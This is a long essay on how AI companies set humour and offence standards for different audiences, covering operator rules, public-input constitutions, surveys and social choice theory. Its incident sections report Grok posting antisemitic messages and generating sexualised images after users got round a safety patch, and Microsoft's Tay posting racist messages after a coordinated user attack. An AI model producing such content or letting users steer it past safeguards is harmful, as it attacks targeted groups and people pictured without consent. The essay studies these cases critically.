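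- **The comedy app.** The operator can explain that its users write for adult clubs, which makes swearing and harsh jokes acceptable. An OpenAI model still has to decide whether the line about the grandmother's cooking demeans anyone. Claude has to consider how it might affect members of the group who hear it.
- **The school tutor.** The operator can ask for gentle humour or none. OpenAI has had special principles for users under 18 since December 2025, as it announced in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Anthropic tells Claude to adjust when there are signs that a user is a minor, but not to guess someone's age from weak evidence.
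- **The bank's help desk.** The bank can forbid jokes, and the customer can't overrule it. If the bank's prompt doesn't mention humour, the model has to infer from the setting that a customer with a blocked card probably doesn't need a comedian.
- **The general chatbot.** There is no operator's prompt to help, so the user's own words count for more. Saying "this is for a club" should make a difference under either text, even though the model can't check it.

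Both companies therefore leave the hardest decision to the model, which must judge whether a particular line is acceptable to a particular audience. Their documents also describe only what the companies want their models to do. A useful audit would send the same joke request in all four settings, with an operator's prompt for the app, the tutor and the help desk and none for the general chatbot. People from each setting would then judge the replies.

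### When the looser product reaches everyone else

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose a different default from the start. When it introduced its chatbot Grok in 2023, it advertised Grok's wit and "rebellious streak" and advised people who hate humour not to use it. People who open such a product know roughly what they are getting. But Grok also replies to posts on the social network X, where readers may have made no such choice.

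In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised. It said that a faulty update, live for about 16 hours, had made Grok draw too heavily on the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI removed the instructions it blamed, which included one not to fear offending people who are politically correct and one to reflect a post's tone and context in the reply.

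The second instruction made whoever had written the post the reference group, so an extremist could set the tone of a reply that thousands of others would read, including the people it attacked. Much of the case for audience-fitted humour is that models should follow this same instruction, which sounds like ordinary good manners. A fitted system therefore needs some way to exclude bad-faith members of its audience, and a minimum standard that still applies when the rest of the conversation ignores it.

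Grok's looser standards also covered sexual material. xAI had offered more sexually explicit content before OpenAI announced its own plan (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Users then got Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, and after a safety patch they could still make sexualised images of people without those people's consent (Axios, 2026, *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*). X later said that it had blocked Grok's account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The user's consent does not justify such images, because the person pictured has not agreed to them. Axios also reports that the episode unsettled OpenAI's investors, which may have made OpenAI more cautious.

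Microsoft had met a similar problem in March 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot for young Americans. Its writers included improvisational comedians, and Microsoft intended it to become more engaging as people talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users, but it had let users influence what Tay said without deciding which users should have that influence. Tay made some of its worst posts after people told it to repeat their words, so it's unclear how much it had learned from its audience and how much it was only repeating.

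### Products for countries and communities

Companies can, to a degree, divide people by age or product because they usually have information such as a date of birth or the app that someone opened. They rarely have such clear information about a person's culture or community, and they have done much less to set separate standards for these groups.

Some chatbots do follow a national standard. When Microsoft apologised for Tay, it contrasted the bot with XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which had about 40 million users and had not caused a comparable scandal. Since 2023 China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain launched a chatbot in 2025 that runs on ALLaM and is meant to suit Arabic speakers and Islamic culture. These products show that a company can sell a chatbot with a national standard, but not that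 the standard matches what people in the country find funny or acceptable. In China, the government sets much of the standard.

Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot, comes closer to serving a community. It answers questions using official Church documents, and anyone who wants Catholic teaching can choose to use it. But the Church is unusually easy to fit because it has recognised authorities and has written down much of what it believes. The chatbot also covers doctrine rather than jokes. A comedy club has no approved texts, so a company would have to learn the club's standard from the audience's reactions, and there is little public evidence of any company doing this.

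## What the public says when asked to set a model's rules

In most of these products, a company or a government chose the standard. Since 2023, a few projects, including one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, have asked members of the public instead. The resulting standards depended both on people's answers and on how the organisers combined them.

### A constitution written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic's constitution for Claude was a list of short principles for how the model should choose between two replies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had the public write another constitution.

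The participants were 1,002 American adults who, as a group, matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The sample couldn't be balanced by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted many junk responses.

Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's short statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, but 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and anything irrelevant, hateful or offensive.

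### How a consensus filter works

The researchers then had to decide which statements would become rules. They used a measure called group-aware consensus, which works as follows:

1. Record every vote in a grid of people and statements.
2. Place each person on a two-dimensional map, so that people who voted alike are close together.
3. Divide the map into opinion groups. Huang and colleagues ended up with two, one nearly twice the size of the other.
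4. For each statement, estimate the share of each group that agrees with it. A "pass" doesn't count as agreement.
5. Multiply these shares to get a score between 0 and 1, and keep the statements with the highest scores.

For a statement *s* and two groups, A and B, the score is

*GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)*

The researchers added the best-scoring statements to the constitution until it had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They matched that number partly because their training method was more likely to work on a list of similar length. The lowest score that got a statement in was 0.723, a cutoff that resulted from the target length and had no democratic significance.

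Suppose that the two opinion groups were the regulars at a comedy club and the parents at a school. With invented votes, the filter might produce these results:

| Proposed rule | Regulars who agree | Parents who agree | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop joking when someone asks you to | 95% | 96% | 0.91 | Kept |
| Be polite | 76% | 98% | 0.74 | Kept |
| Swear if it makes the joke funnier | 90% | 10% | 0.09 | Dropped |
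| Never joke about anyone's ethnicity | 12% | 85% | 0.10 | Dropped |

The score can never be higher than the smaller of the two shares, so a rule is kept only if at least 72.3% of each group agrees with it. Because either group can veto a rule, both can accept the rules that remain. But the regulars lose the rule they care about most and get politeness instead, which nearly all the parents want.

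The two dropped rules conflict only because a single model has to follow one list everywhere, rather than one rule in the club and the other in the school. A consensus filter therefore tends to produce a better single standard, but it discards the information a developer would need to write several.

Both groups might vote for a rule such as "match the joke to the people who will hear it". But to follow that rule, a model would need to know what each group accepts, and that information is in the votes on the rules that were dropped.

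Adding more groups makes the filter stricter. If 90% of every group agrees with a rule, the rule scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. The four-group score would fail the same cut-off.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The filter offers some protection against this. If the club had 800 voters and the school 200, 74% of all voters would support swearing, but the rule would still score only 0.09. The objection holds, though, for minorities that the map doesn't separate into their own group. If an ethnic group makes up a tenth of the regulars and a tenth of the parents, and all its members object to a rule that everyone else likes, the rule still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and becomes part of the constitution. The 1,002 Americans were split into only two opinion groups, so many smaller communities must have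 been in this position.

### Manners in every scenario

The researchers had 75 principles after merging similar statements. About half of the concepts overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

Some statements failed because few people agreed with them, such as one that an AI should be an ordained minister. Others failed because the two groups disagreed about them. The filter dropped a statement that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and also one that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The 75 principles also don't include one of the researchers' initial statements, that the AI should protect free speech even when faced with offensive content.

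Neither constitution mentions humour, but both contain a good deal about tone. In its constitution, Anthropic asked for the reply that would be "most unobjectionable if shared with children" and the one least likely to "offend a sensitive audience". This is direct evidence that at least one developer trained its model for the most easily offended listener, as the lowest-common-denominator theory predicts. The public dropped the test about children but asked for the friendliest reply, the least toxic one, and the one showing "a use of manners in every scenario", a rule that would suit the bank's help desk but not the comedy app.

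The public's list also includes a rule favouring the reply most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter". A model can't always follow this rule and be polite, and nobody asked participants which rule should take priority. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model.

### How the model changed

The researchers tested the effect of the public's rules by training two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

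The model that followed the public's rules also had a different tone. It was more willing than the other model to answer controversial questions that evidence could settle, and it was less polite and deferential when it did. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But it declined to take sides on political opinions more often, so its answers matched those of Americans across the political spectrum slightly less well, by two to three percentage points.

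These examples come from prompts the researchers wrote to bring out differences, so they don't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet tested how well a model trained this way follows each principle.

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and concluded that public input might "transcend partisan divides". But participants voted on general statements without seeing examples of what a model would do, and few people will vote against a general statement in favour of kindness. The researchers acknowledge that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. The regulars and the parents might both endorse "be respectful" but still disagree about the joke on the grandmother's cooking.

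The sample was also entirely American. Anthropic's list had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies. The public's list had no equivalent, although one of the initial statements was that the model should respect non-Western perspectives.

### OpenAI shows people examples

OpenAI avoided the problem of abstract statements by asking people to judge actual replies. When it released a new version of its Model Spec in February 2025, OpenAI said it had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a further exercise that August.

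About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person saw five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each, gave their reasons, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. Some requests came close to questions of taste. One, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, asks for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini, with explicit language allowed.

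OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, which participants never read, and compared the model's rankings with theirs. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

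The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules. OpenAI had already trained that model on human preference data, which may partly explain the agreement. The average is also weak evidence about humour, because the disagreements were at the limits of acceptable speech, where much comedy is.

OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read people's responses and drafted changes, and separately a model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and checked whether it brought the rankings closer together. The proposals went to an internal review, which also considered safety policy, planned products and risks that participants hadn't been asked to think about.

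OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. Three outcomes are known in some detail:

- **Adopted.** The rules now say that political content for a broad audience is allowed whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the old and new wording, and the change is mostly a clarification.
- **Not adopted.** Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people or groups. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).
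- **Deferred.** Many participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said that this needed more research and product work.

Less than two months later, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, OpenAI said it would allow erotica after all, but it shelved the plan in 2026. Participants' support for erotica was evidence for OpenAI to consider, but the company made the decisions.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for this. It points out that participants judged each reply in isolation, so someone could approve of erotica without considering how to keep it from children. But OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to participants, so it's unclear whether hearing about the risks would have changed their minds.

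The public also has the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy. In the running example, participants could more easily influence how warmly ChatGPT tells a joke than whether a joke about the user's own ethnic group counts as demeaning, because the rule on demeaning content ranks highest.

### Keeping the disagreement, then removing it

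In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same participants' answers. It contains about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to 986 requests. Participants rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and some wrote their own.

The data come in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. For the core version, a language model merged similar criteria, then chose up to four highly rated, mutually compatible ones per request, with some human review. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

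In one example, a manager says that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Some participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, while others wanted a neutral tone that neither scolded nor applauded. The core version leaves out both of these criteria for tone and settles only what the reply should cover, which is the legal risks, the stereotype, the benefits of women in leadership and job advertisements aimed at men.

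Small communities have a further disadvantage in the scoring. In the full version, a criterion's weight is

*average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼*

A criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from one person. Participants never saw the criteria that others wrote, so each written criterion had only one rating. If a member of an ethnic group wrote that jokes about a particular festival are hurtful, nobody else in the group could support it.

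A follow-up study with 982 people tested whether the scores predicted preferences for new replies. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60% of the time. As with jokes, the group's preferences were easier to predict than an individual's, and the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time.

The core version did as well as the full one, so removing the conflicting criteria seems to have done almost no harm. But both tests pooled everyone's preferences, so they wouldn't show whether the core version served one community much worse and the others slightly better.

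The full version is the most useful of these exercises as a starting point for several standards, because a developer can give different weights to different people's criteria. Hitzig and colleagues suggest reporting results for subgroups where people disagree. In August 2025, OpenAI said future work could define "multiple defaults" for different perspectives and value systems. In March 2026, it was still investing in collective alignment, but described this as a way for the public to give feedback.

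### What opinion surveys ask

Opinion polls cover more countries, but pollsters rarely ask whether a chatbot should tell jokes, swear or adapt to its user's culture. Their closest questions are about offensive content.

*Who in The World Supports Free Speech* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) reports a survey of 33 countries for the think tank The Future of Free Speech. Support for free speech was highest in Scandinavia, Hungary and Venezuela, and had fallen considerably in Japan, Israel and the United States since 2021. Majorities in all 33 countries supported free speech in general (The Future of Free Speech, 2025). But in every country, fewer than half supported letting AI generate content that might, for example, offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, according to an article the think tank's director wrote for FIRE, an American free-speech group. The think tank campaigns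 for free speech, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this result.

People seem more relaxed about chatbots discussing offensive subjects than about chatbots producing offensive material. For example, a chatbot can explain why a joke about a religion caused a riot without writing a similar joke. Social Media Today reports that in a forum on Meta's AI plans, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, most accepted chatbots addressing potentially offensive topics.

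Satire may face even more opposition. In *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results*, 63% of respondents said that publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to generate realistic images of public figures, and 18% said they should. The question didn't mention satire, and some respondents worried about deepfakes might have made an exception for an obvious caricature.

These survey questions were about what AI should be allowed to do in general, so respondents had to imagine the audience, as raters do when they compare two jokes. A parent might say no while thinking of a child's phone, but not object to what a comedian writes for a club. The answers therefore don't show that people oppose a looser comedy app. A better survey would include questions about the same joke in all four settings of the running example.

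People can strongly favour a separate standard when a survey specifies the audience. Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*, found that 69% of Canadians wanted stricter rules for how chatbots interact with young people, while 6% wanted looser ones. Between 74% and 80% supported particular safeguards, including age verification and content restrictions. These results show support for dividing users by age but give little evidence about dividing them by culture. On that question, PRISM participants were split over how much a model should reflect their own values.

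### Would the losers accept the result?

Any process that chooses one standard will disappoint some people, and the school parents in the example might reject a rule they had voted against. *What are human values* (2024) comes closest to testing this. It describes an exercise in which 500 people, chosen to represent the US population, considered three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. They described the values they thought should guide the reply and judged which were wisest. The method often favoured the values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought abortion advice, without deciding in advance who counted as an expert. OpenAI funded the exercise, according to the project's own post, *OpenAI x DFT*.

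About 89% of participants thought the outcome was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. This is encouraging, but the figure includes people who got what they wanted. If 20% of participants had lost badly and half of them had called the outcome unfair, 90% of all participants could still have called it fair. Participants were also judging a map of values rather than a chatbot they then had to use.

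Huang and colleagues expected low polarisation to make subgroups less likely to reject the rules, but they didn't follow up with the people whose statements had failed. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants who wanted erotica or tailored political content how they felt about its decisions.

A constitution based on a single vote also becomes outdated as norms change, like the slowest-learning assistants in the simulations by Tomašev and colleagues. Even people who accepted it in 2023 might not accept it now.

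## Who may choose the standard, and what is fair to those outside the group

The companies that ran the public-input exercises kept the final decision. Whether anyone should accept that depends on whether it is legitimate. Roughly, a decision is legitimate if the people who lose by it still have good reason to go along with it.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that designers don't need to find the true moral theory. Even if someone found it, they couldn't prove it to everybody else, because reasonable people hold different values, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. He looks instead for principles that people who disagree could still regard as fairly chosen. He also thinks a vote can add to a good argument by showing that people have actually endorsed a principle. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* adds that principles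 gain legitimacy only if the people concerned already have a recognised right to speak about them.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, observe that the question of which values a model should follow soon becomes a question of whose values. People choose which traits matter, such as harmlessness, and decide what those traits mean for a particular joke.

### Five possible choosers

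The developer has the most practical claim to choose the standard, because it knows how its model fails and critics will blame it for what the model writes. But that knowledge doesn't qualify it to judge a joke about a grandmother's cooking, and users didn't elect the company. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) object to the concentration of power, arguing that companies use alignment to decide which views a model repeats and which it suppresses, and so spread the outlook of already influential institutions. They doubt that consultation changes much, since Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. Their argument is stronger for history and politics than for jokes, but a company that treats all of a community's humour as too risky is also deciding which communities people hear from.

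An operator can defend its choice of standard by pointing to a narrow purpose that its users understand. A bank may keep its help desk formal, and customers who want jokes can find them elsewhere. A school has a weaker claim to choose the standard, because its pupils must attend.

Communities know their own implicit norms and have to live with the results, so they are better placed than outsiders to judge what suits them. This doesn't entitle them to decide what happens to outsiders. Individual users are in a similar position. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. On that principle, the stand-up may read any joke at home, but may perform it only if doing so doesn't harm others.

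Governments can claim an electoral mandate to choose the standard, and they can make it binding on everyone. But they are also among comedians' favourite targets, which is a good reason not to let them set standards of humour.

### A government chooses for itself

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. Models should be truthful about facts, and they should be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

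The order's exception for prompted partisanship seems to allow a model to write a mock campaign speech when an official asks for one. Vendors can also comply by disclosing a model's system prompt or specifications, which would presumably cover a house style. On this reading, the order restricts hidden defaults far more than standards that users request.

However, the order favours one side. Its example of a dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and Brookings, a Washington think tank, asks what freedom from such dogmas means in practice. In the order, Trump also complains that one model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups. Comedians in Edinburgh had complained that a chatbot favoured a white man's monologue over one about Asian women. Trump and the comedians both object to unequal treatment but disagree about who suffers from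 it.

Trump concedes in the order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. Under the order, the government acts as a customer, and its claim to choose the standard resembles the bank's. But it is a very large customer, and a developer that prefers to maintain one model may give everyone the version it sells to the government.

Officials have since turned the order into contract terms. Guidance from Vought, the White House budget director, gave agencies until March 2026 to update their buying policies and to let staff report outputs that break the principles (*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). It lapses after two years unless he extends it. Hickok criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves (*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft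 and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a later draft contract clause, partly over its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). In October 2026 the government's main purchasing agency issued a contract policy anyway (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026), and the Pentagon issued its own guidance (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). A later president could replace all of these rules with ones based on a different idea of neutrality.

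### Adding up preferences

Perhaps everyone affected should have a say. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that developers already combine conflicting judgments when they train a reward model, usually without saying how. They would prefer developers to do this deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

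The field began with a discouraging result. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the outcome. Sensible methods can therefore disagree. Conitzer and colleagues show this with 23 voters and three options, which here become three replies to a request for a joke:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
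|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pun | Roast | Anecdote |
| 4 | Pun | Anecdote | Roast |
| 9 | Roast | Anecdote | Pun |
| 4 | Anecdote | Pun | Roast |
| 2 | Anecdote | Roast | Pun |

- **Borda count** gives two points for a first place and one for a second. The anecdote wins with 25 points, ahead of the roast with 24 and the pun with 20.
- **Instant runoff** removes the reply with the fewest first places, which is the anecdote. The pun then beats the roast by 12 votes to 11.
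- **Ranked pairs** compares two replies at a time. Majorities prefer the pun to the roast (12 to 11), the roast to the anecdote (13 to 10) and the anecdote to the pun (15 to 8), which goes round in a circle. The method drops the narrowest majority, and the roast wins.

Whoever chooses how to count raters' votes can choose which joke wins. Some standard training methods implicitly use the Borda count, which handles near-duplicates badly, so a developer could change the winner just by showing raters two versions of the same pun.

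Raters can manipulate the result too. Suppose a parent thinks a joke deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two other raters to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, while a rating of 0 pulls it down to 4, closer to what the parent wants. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 whether or not the parent exaggerates.

### Three groups and five outcomes

Another invented example shows the possible benefits and drawbacks of separate standards. Groups A, B and C make up 70%, 20% and 10% of a model's users. The table shows how much each group values each arrangement, with the average weighted by group size.

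| Arrangement | A | B | C | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict standard for all | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Middle standard for all | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Loose standard for all | 9 | 5 | 0 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Separate standards | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Separate standards, but A's jokes reach C | 9 | 7 | 3 | 8.0 | 3 |

If everyone has to share one standard, the loose one does best on average and would win a majority vote, but the middle one is best for the worst-off. Gabriel describes the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Gabriel tentatively suggests that such people might want AI to do the most for those who are worst off. If so, they would choose the middle standard, though people willing to gamble on belonging to group A would still choose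 the loose one.

Separate standards give each group its favourite, but one group's standard can still harm another group. Suppose that A's jokes reach C, through clips or classmates, and lower C's score by 5 points to 3, half of what it had under the middle standard. The average barely changes because C is small. Separate standards would keep a higher average than any single standard until C lost 12 points, which is more than the whole scale. Someone concerned with the worst-off would return to the middle standard once C lost more than 2.

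Whether C should welcome separate standards also depends on the alternative. C gets 3 with separate standards, which is worse than the 6 it would get from a considerate developer but better than the 0 it would get if the majority set one standard for everybody.

A compromise may do better than either. Suppose A accepts a slightly stricter standard, which is worth 8 to A and reduces C's loss from 5 to 2. The groups then get 8, 7 and 6, so none is worse off than under the middle standard and two are better off.

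These sums assume that a 6 means the same to every group, which is hard to check. It is also debatable whether missing out on favourite jokes makes anyone "worst off" in a sense that deserves priority. The case for priority is stronger if C is a minority that already faces contempt, because the jokes add to a real disadvantage.

Conitzer and colleagues compare having separate AI systems to friends splitting up for dinner when they can't agree on a restaurant. They acknowledge that splitting may divide people unnecessarily, that some institutions need a single system, and that separate systems might conflict. The comparison also leaves out the effects of one group's system on people outside the group, since what friends order at one restaurant doesn't affect those eating at another.

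### One base model, many branches

Leibo and colleagues would divide the choice among model providers, communities and app makers. A provider builds a general model and remains responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Communities and app makers then adapt copies of it to their own sense of what is appropriate. They can also start from somebody else's adapted copy, as a firm that needs an ordinary tech-support bot might do. The result is a tree of models with the base model at its root. A comedy app for a religiously conservative country and one for a secular country could use adapted copies of the same base model but tell very different jokes.

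They regard legitimacy as a form of appropriateness: it depends on how a powerful organisation's actions look to the people with less power. They list five properties that may help to secure it:

1. **Decentralisation and specialisation.** Small communities and app makers can set and maintain their own standards.
2. **Context.** The system uses more information about the situation, such as whether it is in a comedy club or a home.
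3. **Dynamism.** It keeps learning as the culture changes.
4. **Democratic learning.** It learns from all its users all the time, but doesn't apply one group's lessons to another unless the two have something in common.
5. **Transparency about central decisions.** Designers disclose the norms they build in, and whether a model follows a particular group's culture.

The list is sensible, but using context and keeping up with change have more to do with quality than consent, because a monopolist could do both as well as anyone. The more serious problem is that none of the five properties gives outsiders a say. A club's model could be specialised, current, open about its norms and trained by every regular, and still produce jokes that mock people who never go there.

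Leibo and colleagues also suggest that the base model could keep learning from its branches without revealing their private data. This could improve the default, but it could also carry one club's taste into the model everybody shares, the kind of transfer their fourth property should prevent.

Every member benefits from a well-trained bot, but most would rather let others give the feedback that trains it. Leibo and colleagues recognise this free-rider problem, though they think that giving feedback can also earn members some trust. If only the keenest regulars give feedback, the club's model will reflect their taste.

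### Can people leave?

The proposal relies on people leaving communities they dislike. Leibo and colleagues expect users to do this much as residents in the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 model move to the places whose public services suit them. Communities would then have to compete for members, and one that tolerated harmful discrimination would struggle to attract them.

Tiebout's model assumes that people can move easily. Leibo and colleagues doubt that this holds for communities with close ties. On social media, they write, some people left the large networks for smaller ones with norms they preferred, but many stayed despite their disagreements because their audience or income was there.

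Discontent can go unnoticed when people would lose a lot by leaving. Suppose a regular values the club's standard at 4 points and another club's at 7. Moving would gain them 3 points, but if they would also lose friends and bookings worth 5 points, they will stay, and the club's managers will see no difference between them and a satisfied member.

How well exit works depends on the setting. A stand-up comedian can switch writing apps fairly easily if there is a good alternative. Few people would change banks over a chatbot's tone, and a thirteen-year-old can't change schools over a joke. Members of an ethnic group can't leave it, and outsiders hurt by spillover from a group's standard have nothing to leave.

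Leaving can also make a community worse. If the three regulars who object to cruel jokes go elsewhere, the model will learn only from the remaining seven. And if most communities build on the same few base models, someone who dislikes a company's fundamental rules may still be subject to them after moving to another community. Communities that are hard to leave therefore need ways for members to object without leaving, such as votes and a complaints process.

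### Who speaks for the group

Conitzer and colleagues suggest several ways to choose the people who give feedback. A developer could draw a representative sample, let people elect representatives, or let them delegate their say to someone they trust. They add that small children may need somebody to represent them. A club could use any of these methods, but an ethnic group has no membership list, so even drawing a sample would require someone to decide who belongs.

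Peter and Devlin would let dissenters split off. In their example, communities train models that portray them as characters in video games. Bankers who dislike the general banking model can set up "bankers for Bitcoin" and train their own. This is reasonable for game characters because the communities don't have to agree with each other.

But each split leaves fewer people to give ratings and pay for the work, and Peter and Devlin concede that many communities already lack the money and expertise. They also warn against combining existing models to represent people who belong to several groups. For example, elderly working-class people might be wary of authority in a way that neither an "elderly" model nor a "working-class" one would capture, so someone would have to ask them directly.

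Splitting off also doesn't help people who want to stay. A gay member of a religious community may want its chatbot to stop mocking gay people, rather than a separate chatbot. A fair process could let the majority decide how rude jokes can be in general but give members extra weight on jokes about people like them. That would break the rule that every vote counts equally, which Conitzer and colleagues call anonymity. They think developers may sometimes have reason to break it, for example when some raters have more experience.

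### People who are the butt of the joke

A model that learns from its users' approval and disapproval learns nothing from people who aren't in the room.

Conitzer and colleagues say that the preferences of everybody an AI system will affect should ideally count. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines legitimate stakeholders more narrowly, as groups whose welfare, rights, role, expertise or accountability a decision materially affects. An ethnic group that a model regularly mocks would qualify under either definition. But landlords and politicians might qualify too, and there would be very little satire if everyone a joke could hurt had a veto.

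Peter and Devlin propose giving communities something close to a veto in video games. A community would license its model to a game studio and could withdraw the licence if it disliked a storyline. They cite a Māori community that developed data about itself and controls who may use it. This arrangement works for characters that claim to represent a community, but applying it to jokes would let a church or a ruling party forbid mockery of itself.

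It seems fairer to give the people joked about a say but not a veto. Their objections should probably count for more when they have little power, when the joke attacks who they are rather than what they have done, and when it is likely to spread beyond the group. A developer could pay members of the joked-about group to rate the kinds of jokes a club's model writes most often, then tighten the model's standard where they report serious hurt. In the earlier example, A might use such ratings to find the tighter standard that loses it 1 point and spares C 3.

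People outside the group need less protection from jokes a model drafts privately for a stand-up comedian than from a bot that posts in public, because a private draft has not yet hurt anyone. Once the comedian performs a joke and somebody posts a clip, the model cannot control who sees it, and responsibility shifts to the comedian and the platform.

### Where the shared floor lies

Some communities would choose standards that nobody should supply. Leibo and colleagues imagine an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They see no single answer to whether the base model's provider should stop this, because stopping it could also be an abuse of power. They suggest writing the policy with the communities' participation. But Peter and Devlin think communities that advocate violence shouldn't get a platform, and they warn that people can use cultural values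 to justify oppression.

Gabriel gives three reasons for principles that stand above any one society. Governing a territory doesn't by itself give someone the right to decide how AI is used there, even if an oppressive practice is popular. Decent people with different moral codes often come into conflict, so they need some broader agreement. And a global technology can't easily be divided into local versions.

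He considers human rights a promising basis for such principles because people in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have endorsed them for their own reasons. But the most widely supported rights, such as protection from violence, give designers little guidance about jokes, and the rights that would give more guidance have less support. A minimum based on human rights would presumably stop a model from helping to incite violence against a minority, but it would let communities and operators decide whether to allow most ethnic jokes. OpenAI's ban on demeaning content goes well beyond that minimum, so it needs a further justification.

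Agreement among published ethics codes wouldn't provide a global standard. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found broad agreement on five principles, including justice and privacy, but the documents differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America were underrepresented.

A model should apply the floor, whatever it contains, before weighing anything else. Bao and colleagues point out that when developers add scores together, a high score on one criterion can hide a serious violation of another. For example, a joke that gets 9 for humour and −6 for threatening someone totals 3 and beats a harmless pun that totals 2. A model that rejects threats before comparing totals will choose the pun.

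This also suggests collecting judgments for the floor differently from judgments for everything above it. Kirk and colleagues distinguish datasets that define terms in detail, so that everyone applies one view, from datasets that leave terms open to capture a range of views. Detailed definitions suit the floor, because it has to mean the same thing everywhere, while open terms suit the standards above it, such as a club's taste.

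Rules for adapting models are harder to enforce than to write. A provider can check what happens on its own servers, but someone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away. If the reports about OpenAI's trouble with erotica are right, even well-meaning changes can damage safeguards, so each adapted copy needs its own safety test.

### Knowing the audience without profiling the user

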